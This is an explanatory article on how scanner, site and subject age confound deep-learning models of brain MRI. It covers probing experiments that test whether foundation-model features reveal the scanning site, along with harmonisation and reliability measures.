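# Making brain MRI deep-learning models robust to scanning site and subject age

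## How scanner, site and age enter brain MRI data

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio waves to make pictures of the inside of the body. Researchers and hospitals use deep-learning models on brain MRI scans to outline anatomical structures, detect disease and estimate a person's age. A deep-learning model is a neural network with many layers. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs match known answers on example scans. These models often lose accuracy on scans from hospitals or age groups missing from their training data.

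A site is a place that acquires scans, together with its scanner, its settings and the people it recruits. A site effect is a difference between scans from different sites that does not come from the brains themselves. Suppose a hospital wants a model that recognises dementia. It combines scans of 500 patients from the scanner in its memory clinic with scans of 500 healthy volunteers from a research scanner across town. The two groups differ in their brains, and the model should use that difference. But they were also scanned on different machines, probably differ in age, and differ in how still they lay during the scan.

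### How an MRI image is formed

The MRI signal comes mainly from hydrogen nuclei in water. The scanner's magnet lines up a small surplus of these nuclei along its field, and a short radio pulse tips their combined magnetisation sideways, where it induces a voltage in a receiver coil around the head. The magnetisation then grows back along the field with a time constant T1, while the sideways part, which produces the signal, fades with a time constant T2. Both constants depend on the tissue. Carpentries Incubator's *sMRI Acquisition and Modalities* lists T1 as 800 milliseconds in white matter (mostly nerve fibres), 1,300 in grey matter (the cortex and other tissue rich in cell bodies) and 4,000 in cerebrospinal fluid (CSF). The corresponding T2 values are 80, 110 and 500 milliseconds.

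The operator chooses how often to repeat the pulse (the repetition time, TR) and how long to wait after each pulse before recording (the echo time, TE). The full programme of pulses and timings is the pulse sequence. Jog, Hoopes and colleagues (2019), in *PSACNN*, treat the brightness S of a voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel, as a function of tissue properties and scanner settings. For a simple sequence called FLASH the function is

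S = G ρ sin α × (1 − E) / (1 − E cos α) × e^(−TE/T2∗), with E = e^(−TR/T1).

Here ρ is the density of hydrogen nuclei, α is the angle by which the pulse tips the magnetisation, and T2∗ is a shortened T2 that includes the effect of unevenness in the magnetic field. G is the gain, an amplification factor with no fixed value. Doubling G doubles every voxel value without any change in the brain, so MRI intensities have no fixed unit. In computed tomography, a voxel value corresponds to a property of the tissue. MRI values can vary between scanners and even within one scanner, according to *Intensity standardization methods in magnetic resonance imaging of head and neck cancer*.

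Gain alone would be easy to undo by dividing every voxel by the brightness of some reference tissue. Differences in TR and TE are harder to undo because they change the brightness of tissues relative to each other, which no single scaling factor can correct. For example, with a flip angle of 90 degrees, the same ρ everywhere, T2 in place of T2∗, and the relaxation times above, a TR of 500 milliseconds and a TE of 10 milliseconds give relative signals of 0.41 for white matter, 0.29 for grey matter and 0.12 for CSF. White matter is then 1.41 times as bright as grey matter, and raising TR to 800 milliseconds lowers that ratio to 1.33.

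Images with a short TR and TE, like these two, are T1-weighted. White matter is bright, grey matter is darker and CSF is nearly black. T1-weighted images are the usual choice for measuring anatomy. A long TR and a long TE give a T2-weighted image. With a TR of 4,000 milliseconds and a TE of 100 milliseconds, the order reverses, with CSF at 0.52, grey matter at 0.38 and white matter at 0.28. Many lesions also appear bright because they contain extra water. FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) is a T2-weighted sequence with an extra pulse timed so that the CSF signal is near zero when recording starts, which makes lesions next to the fluid-filled spaces stand out.

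Unlike FLASH, most sequences have no exact equation. MPRAGE, a widely used T1-weighted sequence, has published equations, but Jog and colleagues point out that manufacturers and software versions implement the sequence differently. An image calculated from these equations and the settings in the file header will therefore differ systematically from the one the scanner produces.

### What differs between sites

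*Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour, 2025) groups the technical sources of variation into hardware, acquisition and post-processing. Head motion belongs with these because it also changes the image without any change in the brain.

| Source | What varies | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Field strength | Commonly 1.5 or 3 tesla (T), with a range from 0.55 to 7 | A stronger field raises signal relative to noise and lengthens T1, which shifts grey–white contrast |
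| Vendor | Pulse shapes, preparation pulses, readout, gradient hardware | Contrast differs at equal settings; imperfect gradients distort shapes far from the centre |
| Receiver coil | Layout and number of channels | Noise level changes, and brightness drifts slowly across the head |
| Sequence settings | TR, TE, flip angle, voxel size | Contrast changes; larger voxels blur thin structures such as the cortex |
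| Reconstruction | Combination of coil signals, filters, corrections | Sharpness, noise texture and ringing near edges change |
| Head motion | How still the person lies | Blurring, ghosting (faint displaced copies) and fine arcs |

Copying one site's settings to another does not remove the difference between vendors. Yang and colleagues explain that signals can differ even at identical TE, TR, field of view and matrix size, because operators mostly cannot control the pulse shapes, readout paths and other details. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large American study, optimised its T1-weighted protocol across all its sites. Even so, *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets* (Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl, 2020) cites an earlier analysis in which the volumes measured in one person varied roughly ten times as much between scanners as between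 repeat scans on one scanner.

How much such differences affect anatomical measurements depends on the machines and the brain region, so no single correction for 3 T works everywhere. *Comparison of structural MRI brain measures between 1.5 and 3 T* used data from a Scottish cohort born in 1936. The volumes of 68 cortical regions measured 10.8% larger on average at 3 T, with a range from 7.0% smaller to 28.6% larger, and the cortex measured 0.089 mm thicker. A Saudi comparison, *The efficacy of multisite MRI scanners for total brain volume measurements*, found that total brain volume was only 0.6% lower at 3 T. In *Volumetry of Selected Brain Regions*, which compared several scanners and coils, brain-tissue volumes differed between manufacturers and field strengths, though the differences between some pairs of machines were not significant. The volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers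 inside the brain, did not differ significantly.

Raw intensities differ more between collections than volumes do. *Rxnat*, a paper on software for image repositories, plotted T1-weighted intensities from two public collections, and the curves differed between the collections even within a single tissue class.

Head motion during a structural scan, which takes about five minutes, varies with the person as well as the site. *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI* cites earlier work that linked worse motion artefacts to lower estimates of total grey matter. *Tourette syndrome research highlights 2015* describes an experiment in which twelve healthy adults lay still or moved deliberately. Their apparent grey-matter volume fell by about 0.7% for each millimetre per minute of motion. At that rate, a patient who moved 5 mm per minute more than a volunteer would appear to have about 3.5% less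 grey matter. The effect remained after the experimenters excluded scans that failed a strict quality check. Savalia, Agres and colleagues (2016), in *Motion‐related artifacts in structural brain images*, found that motion increased with age in 266 healthy adults between 20 and 89. Gilmore, Buser and Hanson (2021), in *Variations in structural MRI quality significantly impact commonly used measures*, note that children also move more than adults, and patients more than controls. Some of the patients' apparent loss of grey matter in the dementia example may therefore be caused by head motion.

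### Measurement differences and sampling differences

Data from two sites can differ because of measurement or sampling. Measurement differences cover everything technical about how people are scanned. Sampling differences are differences in who is scanned, including their age, sex, education, severity of illness and any other factor that affects who takes part. An ordinary multi-site dataset mixes the two, since each site has its own scanner and its own participants.

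Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, separated them with travelling subjects, people who go from scanner to scanner. Their data were functional MRI, which tracks brain activity over time, and they measured connectivity, the correlation of activity between pairs of regions. Nine healthy men visited 12 sites for 411 scanning sessions. Since the men were the same everywhere, differences between sites in their scans had to be measurement differences. The researchers also had 805 patients and healthy controls from nine sites, most of whom had been to only one. They then fitted a linear model to both sets at once, restricting the larger set to sites that followed a common protocol. For a patient or control the model was

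connectivity = average + measurement bias of the site + sampling bias of the site + effect of the disorder + noise.

For travellers, the participants scanned at several sites, the equation had a term for the individual in place of the sampling and disorder terms. Measurement bias appeared in both this equation and the one for other participants, so the travellers' scans helped estimate it, and the remaining site differences could be attributed to sampling.

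Each term's spread across the 35,778 connections indicates its size. The spread was largest for individual differences (0.066), followed by measurement bias (0.041), schizophrenia (0.038), depression (0.033), autism (0.030) and sampling bias (0.021 to 0.027). The scanner therefore affected the data more than the illnesses did, despite the common protocol. These figures are for functional connectivity and come from nine young men, so they can't be applied directly to structural MRI, but the distinction between measurement bias and sampling bias still applies there.

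The same study tested whether sampling differences between sites were due only to chance in small samples. A model in which each site draws from its own subpopulation fitted better than one in which all sites draw from a common population. With only six sites, the evidence is weak (p = 0.047 for the difference in predictive error). If the result holds, a representative dataset requires more hospitals, because scanning more people at one hospital cannot make its sample representative.

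The travellers' scans could not correct for how patients were recruited. All the autism patients came from a single site, so any peculiarity in that site's recruitment remained in the estimated effect of autism. The dementia example has the same weakness, because scanning a few volunteers on both machines would reveal the scanner difference but not how the clinic's patients differ from patients elsewhere. Sampling differences also matter for harmonisation, which is any procedure meant to remove site effects while keeping biological differences. A method that subtracts the whole difference between two sites also removes the part due to sampling.

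### How the brain changes with age

Age is the sampling difference with the largest visible effect on anatomy. Bethlehem, Seidlitz and colleagues (2022), in *Brain charts for the human lifespan*, combined 123,984 scans of 101,457 people, from before birth to age 100, into growth charts like those for height and weight. In these charts, the cortex is thickest at 1.7 years. Cortical grey matter reaches its largest volume at 5.9 years and then declines almost in a straight line. Grey matter deep in the brain peaks at 14.4 years. White matter peaks at 28.7 years and declines faster after 50. The ventricles grow until age 2, stay level until about 30, and then expand slowly until the sixth decade, when their growth starts to accelerate.

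The brain changes fastest at the start of life, as *White matter microstructure and macrostructure brain charts across the human lifespan* also found from 26,199 scans. In the first months, much of the white matter has not yet acquired myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres, so it looks darker than grey matter on a T1-weighted image, unlike in adults. In old age, the signs of dementia overlap with those of healthy ageing, since both include thinner cortex and larger ventricles. Ventricle size also varies most between people then, so the overlap is widest in the age group a dementia classifier has to handle.

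### Why age and site go together in public data

Researchers recruit participants to suit each study's question, so a study of adolescence scans children and a study of Alzheimer's disease scans people in their seventies. Each study also has its own scanners. Wachinger and colleagues pooled 17 public datasets, and a selection of them shows how narrow the age ranges can be.

| Dataset | People | Mean age (standard deviation) | Sites |
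|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD, adolescent development | 8,751 | 9.9 (0.6) | 29 |
| GSP, healthy adults | 1,563 | 21.5 (2.8) | 5 |
| HCP, healthy adults | 1,113 | 28.8 (3.7) | 1 |
| UK Biobank, general health | 14,362 | 62.8 (7.5) | 2 |
| ADNI, Alzheimer's disease | 1,682 | 73.6 (7.2) | 62 |
| NKI, wide age range | 624 | 38.4 (22.5) | 1 |
| OASIS, wide age range | 415 | 52.8 (25.1) | 1 |

Age and sex alone, without the image, predicted which dataset a person came from with 37.9% accuracy, compared with 7.8% by chance. Diagnoses are also unevenly distributed across datasets. In ADNI, 1,144 of the 1,682 people have a diagnosis, while nobody in HCP does. Luu, Benedichuk and colleagues (2025) examined 54 datasets in *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* and found that the largest consist almost entirely of healthy or ageing people, while people with tumours,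 stroke or multiple sclerosis are found in small ones.

When two factors vary together so that their effects are hard to separate, they are confounded. A little algebra shows how complete the problem can be. Let x be a brain measurement for a person of age a at site s, and write

x = μ + βa + γₛ + e,

where μ is a constant, β the effect of one year of age, γₛ the effect of the site and e noise. If everybody at site s has the same age aₛ, one can add any number c to β, subtract c × aₛ from each γₛ, and every prediction stays the same. More scans of this kind do not help. What helps is people of different ages at one site, as in NKI and OASIS, or sites whose age ranges overlap.

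This difficulty also affects the growth charts, because Bethlehem and colleagues estimated the age curves and the offsets between studies together. In their curves, grey matter peaked two to three years later than in earlier reports, which used smaller samples with narrower age ranges.

### Shortcuts, and the terms for describing a model

Training lowers the average error on the example scans using any pattern that helps. In the dementia example, the scanner separates patients from volunteers perfectly and leaves traces throughout the image. Brain shrinkage is a less reliable cue because it varies between patients and overlaps with normal ageing. The scanner is therefore a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the signal of interest. Age can be another shortcut if the patients average 75 and the volunteers 60. Testing on new scans from the same two machines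 would not reveal the problem, since the scanner cue still works on them. Accuracy could fall to chance at a third hospital that uses one scanner for everyone, because the scanner would no longer distinguish patients from volunteers.

Shortcuts can be hidden in the features a network computes from a scan. The network's first part, the encoder, condenses millions of voxels into a vector of numbers, which researchers call a representation, an embedding or simply features. A foundation model is a network that its developers pretrain on a large collection of scans so that others can reuse it for many tasks. Reusing one takes the least computation when the encoder is frozen, which means its weights stay unchanged and the user trains only a probe, a simple classifier or regression, on its features. Freezing the encoder does not protect the dementia classifier from shortcuts, because the probe can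 use any information about the scanner that the features contain.

Brain age is the age that a model predicts from a scan, and the brain-age gap is predicted minus actual age. Models are usually scored by mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the error in years. An MAE is hard to interpret without the age range of the test data. Predicting 9.9 years for every child in ABCD would give an MAE below 0.6 years, while predicting the mean age for everyone in UK Biobank would give roughly 6 years. Brain-age models also tend to overestimate the age of young people and underestimate the age of old people, which is called age bias.

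For classifiers, accuracy is misleading when one class is much larger than the others. If a clinic sees 90 healthy people and 10 with dementia, a model that labels everyone healthy is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, so this model would score 50% (the average of 100% and 0%), the same as guessing. Neither score reveals a shortcut unless the test scans come from somewhere new, such as a held-out site, whose scans are used only for testing.

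## Testing whether a model's features reveal the scanning site

A disease classifier built on frozen features can use the scanner as a shortcut only if the features contain information about the scanner. Training a second classifier to predict the scanning site from the same features tests whether they do. High accuracy on new scans shows that the features contain this information, but separate tests are needed to determine whether pretraining put it there and whether the disease classifier uses it.

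### How to run the probe

The steps below follow Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*.

1. Collect scans from several sites and prepare them exactly as a user of the model would.
2. Freeze the encoder and pass every scan through it. The output consists of channels, each a coarse three-dimensional map of one filter's response. Average each channel over space, which leaves one vector of numbers per person.
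3. Put 70% of the people in a training set and 30% in a test set, with the same mix of sites in both. If some people have several scans, keep all of a person's scans on one side, because otherwise the probe can succeed by recognising the person.
4. Train a linear probe to predict site on the first set and score it on the second.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with many random splits (Rahbar used 50) and report the mean and the range.
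6. Repeat the whole test on an untrained copy of the encoder, which has the same architecture but random weights, and on the raw image, shrunk until it has few enough voxels for a linear probe.

The linear probe is a logistic regression. For a feature vector z it gives site k the probability

p(k) = e^(wₖ·z + bₖ) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ·z + bⱼ),

where the sum runs over all sites, and training sets only the weights w and the constants b. Each site's term depends on a weighted sum of the features, so the probe cannot find information that is present only in more complicated combinations. To check for such information, Rahbar also trained a small neural network on the same features. Its site scores stayed within about 0.03 of the linear ones.

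The controls in step 6 help explain a high site score from a pretrained encoder. If the raw images score equally high, site was easy to read from the scans before any network processed them. If the untrained copy of the encoder does too, the architecture preserves site information without any learning. Pretraining explains the high score only if the untrained copy scores clearly lower. In Rahbar's study, both controls together took a few hours on GPUs.

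Scores for different targets need a common scale, because guessing is right half the time for sex but only one time in six for six sites. Rahbar therefore corrects balanced accuracy for chance:

d = (bAcc − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

where bAcc is the balanced accuracy and K the number of classes. A guessing probe has a d of 0 and a perfect one a d of 1. With six sites and a balanced accuracy of 0.95, d is (0.95 − 0.167) / 0.833 = 0.94. With two classes, a balanced accuracy of 0.62 gives a d of only 0.24. Rahbar sets negative values to zero. This makes no difference to a score near 0.9, but if one does it on every split before averaging, a probe that only guesses ends up slightly above zero. Age is a number and not a class, so for age Rahbar reports R², the share of the variation in age that the probe explains. R² also runs up to 1, but an R² of 0.4 and a d of 0.4 do not measure the same thing.

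### Earlier tests on measurements and images

In earlier work, Wachinger and colleagues predicted which study a brain scan came from without using a pretrained encoder. They used only anatomical measurements, 55 volumes and 70 cortical thicknesses per person, which standard software had computed from 35,320 scans in 17 studies. They cut the two largest studies down to about 1,500 people each and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Among healthy people it was right 71.5% of the time. Age and sex alone gave 37.9%, so much of the signal came from something else, either the scanners or unrecorded differences between the participants. The errors suggest that the participants contributed, because the forest tended to confuse ABCD with other studies of children and adolescents. It almost never confused HCP, which has one site and strict admission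 criteria, with any other study.

In *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019) compared 296 people from UK Biobank with 296 from Cam-CAN, a study of ageing in Cambridge, matching the groups for age and sex. Both studies used 3 T Siemens scanners with 32-channel coils and very similar T1-weighted protocols. The researchers removed the skull from each image, corrected slow drifts in brightness, aligned the brains to a template and rescaled the intensities to the same mean and spread. The images then looked alike to the eye, but a random forest still told the two studies apart with 97.0% accuracy. When the alignment also stretched every brain to the template's overall size, accuracy rose to 98.8%, perhaps because resampling the voxels leaves traces that depend on the original image. Accuracy was between 80% and 97% with maps of grey matter, which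 contain no raw intensities.

Telling two studies apart is easy, since a classifier needs only one reliable difference. In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, to predict which of 41 sites a scan came from. They used 1,880 T1-weighted scans, 46% of them from people with Parkinson's disease. Unlike a probe, the network could adjust all its weights to find the site, so its accuracy reflects what the scans contain rather than what a model trained for another purpose keeps.

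The network identified the scanning site correctly for 85% of the test scans. Souza and colleagues then applied histogram matching, a common form of intensity harmonisation that remaps each scan's voxel values so that their distribution resembles that of a reference image. Accuracy was again 85%. Histogram matching applies one remapping to the whole image, so it cannot correct geometric distortion or brightness that varies across the image. Next they discarded intensity and trained the network on deformation maps, which record how much each part of a brain must grow or shrink to fit a standard atlas. Accuracy was still 54%. As a check, they divided the scans at random among ten invented sites, and accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance level.

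The sites scanned people who differed in age and health, which probably accounts for part of the 54%. With deformation maps, the network identified the site of 74% of the healthy participants but only 32% of the patients, and its success was significantly related to age.

### Site in untrained networks and in tiny images

Unlike these experiments, Rahbar's tested what a foundation model adds. It used ABIDE (the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange), a public collection of scans of autistic people and controls from many research centres. The data covered 546 people from six sites in ABIDE-I and 989 people from 15 other sites in ABIDE-II. Rahbar used six of the ABIDE-II sites for a matched comparison. The T1-weighted scans were only lightly prepared. Rahbar resampled them to 1.7 mm voxels, scaled the intensities to between 0 and 1, and cropped or padded each scan to a cube 96 voxels wide, but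 did not remove the skull or align the heads.

The three encoders share one architecture, SwinUNETR, which was designed to outline structures in three-dimensional medical images. The first, BrainSegFounder, was trained without labels on about 41,000 UK Biobank brain scans. The second was trained on computed tomography (CT) scans, and the third had random weights. Each encoder processes a scan in five stages, with 48 channels in the first and 768 in the last, and Rahbar probed the output of every stage. In the table of ABIDE-I results, "Best other" is the highest score among sex, autism diagnosis and age.

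| Stage | Brain-pretrained: site | Brain-pretrained: best other | CT-pretrained: site | CT-pretrained: best other | Untrained: site | Untrained: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

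Site was the easiest target to predict at every stage, and the untrained encoder's features predicted it as well as those of the pretrained encoders. Even random filters respond to brightness, contrast and edges, and averaging hundreds of these responses over the head gives a detailed description of the image's overall appearance, which differs between scanners.

Over 200 splits in which all encoders had the same training and test people, the untrained encoder led one pretrained encoder by an average of 0.007 and the other by 0.018. Rahbar's significance tests on these splits give extremely small p-values, but these mean little by themselves because every split reuses the same 546 people and there are only two pretrained models. The size of the difference is more informative, and it is close to zero.

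Other untrained architectures gave similar results. Rahbar built a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and learns relations between them, and a ResNet, a convolutional network with connections that skip layers. Averaged over three sets of random weights per architecture, the site score at the last stage was 0.92 for the ViT, 0.99 for the ResNet and 0.97 for SwinUNETR. These tests used data from 331 people and one split per set of weights.

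For the raw-image control, Rahbar shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels. These 1,728 numbers, without a network, gave a site score of 0.95, compared with 0.33 for sex and an R² of 0.07 for age. The shrunken images are too coarse to show the cortex, but they do show overall brightness and the head's position in the frame. Rahbar had neither removed the skull nor aligned the heads, so positioning may have contributed to the score. Positioning cannot fully explain why site is predictable in general, because the 2019 experiment by Glocker and colleagues removed positioning cues and still reached 97%. The raw-image score also comes from a single split of the 331 people, with about 17 test scans per site, so one extra error changes it by roughly 0.01.

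Repeating the test with 1.0 mm voxels did not change the overall result. The highest score for any target other than site was 0.43, from the untrained encoder. On ABIDE-II, the other targets scored higher, reaching 0.55 at the third stage of the brain-pretrained encoder, where site scored 0.88. At the last stage, site scored 0.87 for the brain-pretrained encoder, 0.79 for the CT-pretrained one and 0.88 for the untrained one. The gap between site and the clinical targets therefore depends substantially on the dataset.

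The effect of depth also differs between datasets. On ABIDE-I, the site score rose towards the last stage while information about age nearly disappeared, with R² falling from 0.36–0.43 at the third stage to 0.02–0.13 at the fifth. On ABIDE-II, the site score was flat or fell slightly after the third stage. People who reuse an encoder often take its last stage, which kept the least information about age on ABIDE-I. They should probe several stages and choose among them based on the results.

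### How one split can mislead

Rahbar also looked for any target on which pretraining helped, comparing two pretrained encoders with the untrained one on three targets at five stages. On a single split, pretraining led by at least 0.05 in five of the 30 comparisons. The largest lead was for autism diagnosis at the second stage, where the brain-pretrained encoder scored 0.241 and the untrained one 0.084, or 62% and 54% in balanced accuracy. Many papers would report that difference as a success, but over 50 splits their scores differed by 0.023.

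With 50 splits, a pretrained encoder still scored higher than the untrained one by 0.05 or more in one of 30 comparisons, with overlapping intervals, and the untrained encoder scored higher by that much in nine. Thirty comparisons on noisy data will produce a few apparent winners by chance, so a probing study needs repeated splits as well as the untrained control. Site scores are steadier, but they still varied by 0.03 to 0.05 from split to split.

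Every encoder predicted the clinical targets weakly, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of pretraining for diagnosis. The site result is firmer because the scores are high and similar across encoders, but it covers only two pretrained models of one architecture and two collections from autism research.

Differences between the sites' participants could also have raised the site score. When Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features, the site score at the deep stages kept at least 95% of its value. Unrecorded differences, such as how much people moved, could still contribute.

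### When pretraining does add site information

Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, found that pretraining made the dataset much easier to identify from the features of one of their encoders, 3DINO. This large vision transformer (ViT-L) was pretrained without labels on about 100,000 MRI, CT and PET volumes. Using 4,167 volumes from 17 public datasets, they trained linear probes to identify the dataset, as Wachinger and colleagues did, but on frozen features. The probes reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79 when the encoder had random weights and 0.95 after pretraining. Chance is 0.06, so on Rahbar's scale the increase is from 0.78 to 0.95.

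This contradicts any general claim that pretraining leaves site information unchanged. But the information was already in the files, since an untrained convolutional network, DenseNet-121, reached 0.94 on the same scans, and 26 simple statistics, such as intensity percentiles, sharpness and the original voxel dimensions, reached 0.92. The random transformer lost some of that information. Pretraining also improved the same transformer's features for recognising the type of scan (T1-weighted, T1-weighted with contrast agent, T2-weighted or FLAIR), from 0.76 to 0.95. The most likely explanation is that 3DINO learned to describe images in more detail generally, and the details include traces of where the images came from.

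The other models' scores fit this reading. SAM-Med3D, which also learned from a broad collection of medical scans, scored 0.94, and BrainFM, a model for brain MRI, scored 0.93. BrainIAC, another brain model, scored 0.84, below the untrained convolutional network. Rahbar's untrained ViT had reached about 0.92 on six sites, but the two experiments differ in transformer size, scan preparation and task. Naming a dataset can be easier than naming a site. For example, seven of the 17 datasets contain only one type of scan, so recognising the type rules out many answers.

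A low dataset score also does not indicate a better encoder. 3DINO, whose features separated the datasets best, also did best when Luu and Tuchinov tested it on datasets the probe had not been trained on.

Functional MRI provides further but weaker evidence. In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) examined two foundation models for these scans. BrainLM learned by filling in hidden parts of the activity recorded from 424 brain regions, and SwiFT works on the full sequence of three-dimensional images. They compared the frozen features of both models with functional connectivity, which requires no learning. They reduced every set of features to 20 dimensions and trained the same classifiers on each. The table shows the accuracy of logistic regression, in percent, at predicting site and then diagnosis.

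| Collection | Sites | Connectivity | BrainLM | SwiFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBIRN, schizophrenia | 7 | 34.0 / 74.2 | 54.6 / 48.5 | 44.3 / 65.0 |
| ADHD-200, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 9 | 73.7 / 66.2 | 93.9 / 65.4 | 88.6 / 70.2 |
| ABIDE I, autism | 17 | 67.3 / 64.1 | 84.5 / 52.1 | 88.7 / 47.9 |

Features from BrainLM and SwiFT predicted scanning site better than connectivity did in all three collections, and they predicted diagnosis less well in FBIRN and ABIDE I. Tao and colleagues conclude that the models amplify site signatures. Their results support this when connectivity is the baseline, but they did not test untrained copies of the models, so they cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture or the form of the input.

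The missing control matters because networks with random weights do not always preserve site information in functional MRI. Rahbar measured a site score of 0.81 from raw connectivity in 534 people from six ABIDE sites. The score dropped to 0.65 after one untrained layer and to 0.36 after five. For an untrained network applied to the activity over time, the score started at 0.42 and ended at 0.10. An untrained BrainLM might therefore reveal much less about site than the trained one, in which case pretraining would be responsible for the difference.

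### What a linear probe misses after harmonisation

Tao and colleagues then applied ComBat, a statistical method that adjusts the mean and spread of each feature at each site. On ADHD-200, logistic regression's accuracy at predicting the site fell from 93.9% to 27.2% with BrainLM features and from 88.6% to 31.1% with SwiFT features. Always guessing New York University, which supplied 214 of the 760 people, would be right about 28% of the time, so by this test ComBat removed nearly all of the site signal.

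A nonlinear support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between classes, still identified the site of 64.0% of people from BrainLM's features and 52.2% from SwiFT's. ComBat adjusts each feature separately to make it similar across sites, but sites can still differ in how features vary together. A low score from a linear probe is therefore reassuring only if the disease classifier is also linear. A neural network probe is a better test for harmonised features that will be used to train a neural network.

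For SwiFT on ADHD-200, the correction reduced the diagnostic accuracy of logistic regression from 70.2% to 60.1%. Tao and colleagues describe diagnosis as essentially unaffected by the correction, which holds for BrainLM but not for this result. Two of the nine sites in ADHD-200 had scanned only controls, so some of the original accuracy may have come from recognising those sites. Controls make up 64% of the whole collection, so a classifier could score 64% by labelling everyone a control.

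### Readable site and used site

Showing that a model uses site information takes more evidence than showing that its features contain it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) made this argument about patients' race and sex in chest X-ray models, in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, and it applies directly to scanning site. Earlier researchers had frozen a disease model, trained a new last layer to predict race, and taken its success as a sign that the disease model used race. Glocker and colleagues compare this procedure to a diagnostic test with "100% sensitivity but unknown specificity", because it flags every disease model that uses race but also an unknown number that do not.

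A site probe can score perfectly even when the disease classifier never uses site. Suppose a model has two unrelated features, z₁, which measures brain shrinkage, and z₂, which measures image sharpness and depends on the scanner. A disease classifier that computes 1 × z₁ + 0 × z₂ ignores the scanner, while a site probe trained on the same features puts all its weight on z₂ and may reach 100% accuracy. If the classifier and the probe instead use the same direction in the features, a change of scanner also changes the predicted probability of disease.

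When a foundation model's encoder is frozen, whether the classifier on top relies on scanning site depends on the data used to train it. Knowing the site helps to predict the disease only if the proportion of patients differs between sites, so training is less likely to put weight on site when the proportions are equal. Two experiments created such a difference on purpose. In the first, the 2019 brain MRI study by Glocker and colleagues, a random forest predicted sex from Cam-CAN and UK Biobank brain scans that the researchers had stretched to a common size. With equal numbers of men and women from each study, it was right 79.7% of the time. When all the women came from Cam-CAN and all the men from UK Biobank, accuracy rose to 99.0%, almost the same as the accuracy for telling the two studies apart. A milder imbalance, with 80% of one sex in one study and 80% of the other sex in the other,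 gave 84.8%.

Tao and colleagues did the same with diagnosis. Within single sites of ADHD-200, SwiFT's features separated patients from controls with 77% accuracy at one Peking site and 72% at the Kennedy Krieger Institute (KKI). These figures are near what a classifier would get by calling everyone a control. When the researchers took only controls from Peking and only patients from KKI, accuracy was 100%. It was also 100% when they swapped the groups, and when the classifier had to tell one site's controls from the other's. In the tests that confounded site with diagnosis, the classifier was detecting site, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

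Real collections fall between these extremes. Training a classifier to predict the diagnosis from the site label alone, without any image, shows how much a model could gain by recognising sites. *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* reports this baseline for two collections. In the ADHD data, site alone predicted the diagnosis with 66.0% accuracy, and the MRI model reached 67.4%. In ABIDE, site alone reached 55.0% and the MRI model 64.3%. The researchers call both MRI results much higher than the baseline, which is fair for ABIDE but hard to accept for ADHD, where the gap is 1.4 percentage points. The ADHD model may have learned real signs of the disorder, but a model that had learned only to recognise sites could have scored nearly as well.

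The same researchers proposed a more direct check: testing the classifier on a sample with equal numbers of patients and controls from every site. Site carries no information about diagnosis there, so a classifier that relied on it would perform badly. For chest X-rays, Glocker and colleagues similarly resampled their test sets to balance race, age and disease frequency. They also examined the main directions of variation in the features to see whether those that separate patient groups also separate the sick from the healthy. Souza and colleagues, who had shown that site can be identified across 41 centres, did not run any of these checks on a disease classifier, and they state that they did not show whether a model would use the cues they found.

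## Separating scanner effects from differences between people

ABIDE has no scans of the same person at several sites, so Rahbar could adjust the site scores only for recorded differences between participants. Two designs avoid this problem by comparing scans of the same brain. One uses travelling subjects, who are each scanned at several sites, as Yamashita and colleagues did. The other adds simulated artifacts to a single scan.

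### Comparing scanner differences with personal differences

A two-year disagreement between scanners about someone's brain age matters a great deal if the people in a study differ by three years, and much less if they differ by thirty. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) puts this comparison into one number, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people. Take three people with these invented brain-age gaps, in years:

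| | Scanner 1 | Scanner 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Person B | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Person C | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The calculation splits the variance into three parts.

1. Noise. Scanner 2 reads two years higher on average, so each person should score one year below their own average on scanner 1 and one year above it on scanner 2. C does exactly that, while A and B miss by 0.5 years on each scanner. The four squared misses add up to 1, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 2 gives a noise variance of 0.5.
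2. People. The variance of the three personal averages is 14.25. Noise contributes 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 of this, which leaves 14.
3. Scanners. The variance of the two scanner averages is 2. Noise contributes 0.5 / 3 = 0.17, which leaves 1.83.

The ICC for absolute agreement is 14 / (14 + 1.83 + 0.5) = 0.86. The ICC for consistency leaves out the scanner variance and is 14 / (14 + 0.5) = 0.97. Consistency is the right measure if the user will subtract a fixed offset for each scanner, and absolute agreement is right if readings from different scanners go into one analysis uncorrected.

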